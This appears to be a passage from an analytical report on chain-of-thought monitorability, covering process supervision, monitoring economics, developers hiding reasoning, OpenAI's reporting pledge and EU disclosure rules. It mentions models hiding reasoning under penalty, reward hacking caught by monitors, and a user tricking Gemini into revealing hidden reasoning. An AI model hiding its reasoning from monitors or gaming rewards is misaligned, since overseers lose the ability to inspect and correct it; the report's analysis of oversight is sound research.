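*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) compares two ways of building a system. One breaks a task into steps that people understand and checks each step. The other trains the whole system on its final results and lets training determine how it reaches them. Stuhlmüller and Byun, then at the research organisation Ought, favour checking steps. They expect it to work better where good outcomes are slow or hard to measure, as with long-term plans, and to leave less room for gaming the measure. They also warn that a field can get locked into whichever approach it builds on, and that training on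 results is harder to abandon.

The distinction between judging results and judging reasoning explains why reasoning models advanced first in mathematics and programming, where verifiers could reward large numbers of results. The Nvidia team that worked on written proofs had to judge the reasoning itself far more, and most of the examples for its distilled model showed how to judge a proof. However, those judges still assessed finished proofs, and the chain of thought behind each proof could take any form.

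In Google's accident, a penalty on the reasoning led to more hiding. That may not count against the checking Stuhlmüller and Byun have in mind, where the answer depends on the steps, so a bad step leads to a bad answer. A language model's chain of thought can lose an incriminating sentence while the network carries on as before. MAV's written search trees are closer to their proposal, although it is uncertain how far the written values determine the move.

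In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler is more hopeful about competition. He argues that AI can become very capable as a collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and time. People can combine these services and use some of them to help develop new ones, so general ability doesn't require a single agent with broad goals of its own. If he is right, bounded systems should be able to compete, and people should be able to inspect what passes between them.

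AlphaEvolve, with its separate model, scorer and selection code, is close to what Drexler describes. The search for the record elliptic curves also divided the labour, with fast specialised programs doing most of the searching. But general models overtook specialised systems such as AlphaProof, partly because the cost of training a general model is spread over many more uses. A general model can still do bounded jobs, so this is stronger evidence against narrow training than against giving models limited tasks. The records between services, like a loop's log, don't show the reasons for each output, which remain inside the model.

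### What could make developers bear the cost

A rough calculation indicates where monitoring pays. Suppose a system does something harmful in a fraction $q$ of its uses, each incident costs $L$, and monitoring would prevent a fraction $r$ of them. If the developer bears a share $s$ of the damage, readable reasoning is worth up to

$$q\,r\,s\,L$$

per use to that developer. Take one incident in a million uses, damage of $100,000 and a monitor that prevents 60%. If the developer pays for all the damage, monitoring is worth 6 cents per use. If it pays for a tenth, monitoring is worth 0.6 cents. Neither would justify paying 30 to 90 cents more for an answer from a smaller model. For an agent that works for hours with access to a company's internal systems, one incident in a thousand uses would raise the value to $60 even if the developer bore all the damage and nothing else changed.

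Developers pay for monitoring where they bear the damage themselves. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors its leading models for reward hacking and the agents it uses internally for misbehaviour. Hashim adds that reading chains of thought helped OpenAI catch misaligned behaviour while it was training a new model. Many people have also argued that better monitoring could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face much sooner. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) puts the compute cost of OpenAI's internal monitoring at 20%, without explaining what the percentage refers to. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running the monitored agents, it costs much less than the estimate for switching to a smaller model.

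Developers have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning from customers, because rivals can use full chains of thought for distillation. A developer can still read the reasoning it hides. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum with more than 100 comments, customers complained that Gemini's detailed reasoning had vanished from AI Studio, the company's tool for building with its models. One participant reported many ways of tricking the model into revealing the raw text anyway.

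Some customers can get complete chains of thought from other companies' models. OpenAI compared its own models with three of these, including Kimi K2 Thinking. A hospital that has to explain its decisions could choose such a model and accept some loss of ability. But complaints on a forum are weak evidence that customers would pay more. An auditor who only needs to know which files an agent opened, or which payment it approved, can use the harness's log and may not need the model's reasoning.

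In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations signed a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. According to TNW, they also asked companies to publish test results and to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

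In April 2026 OpenAI promised to report monitorability in the system cards of its future leading reasoning models. It also added results to several earlier cards and released most of its tests so that others could do the same. Outside researchers used the tests in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which compares a standard Gemma model with one that generates text by diffusion, refining many words together instead of writing them in order. The diffusion model wrote shorter chains of thought on every test, which would normally make it harder to monitor.

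OpenAI's promise applies only as long as monitorability "remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. draganover reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are now discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. A company that promises to publish a score can also still release a model that is harder to monitor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Rules in the European Union are also mostly about disclosure. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations, safety measures and findings by outside evaluators, and must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation so that outsiders can judge the work. TNW points out that inputs and outputs are what is left when the reasoning no longer appears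 as text. A company could therefore submit everything TNW lists for a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

Liability would raise $s$, the developer's share of the damage, and so make monitoring worth more to the company without anyone having to specify how a model should reason. But it helps only if courts can connect the damage to the model, and a readable record makes that easier. A company that expects to be sued may therefore prefer to have no record, unless the law also requires it to keep one.

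Length penalties are the best-documented case of companies choosing a saving that may make reasoning harder to inspect. Microsoft AI and Meta both used them to shorten their models' reasoning. The experiment with gpt-oss-120b suggests that this can remove steps a monitor needs, although it did not test either company's model. Looping may become another case. Hashim explains that it is commercially valuable because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI accepted some of that trade-off but set a limit on depth.

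Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the 2025 position paper, told critics that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A rival that believes OpenAI has already given up readable reasoning has less reason to keep its own reasoning readable, even if the belief is wrong. Published test scores can correct such a mistake, but if the scores are falling, publishing them also shows rivals that the leader has stopped keeping its reasoning readable.
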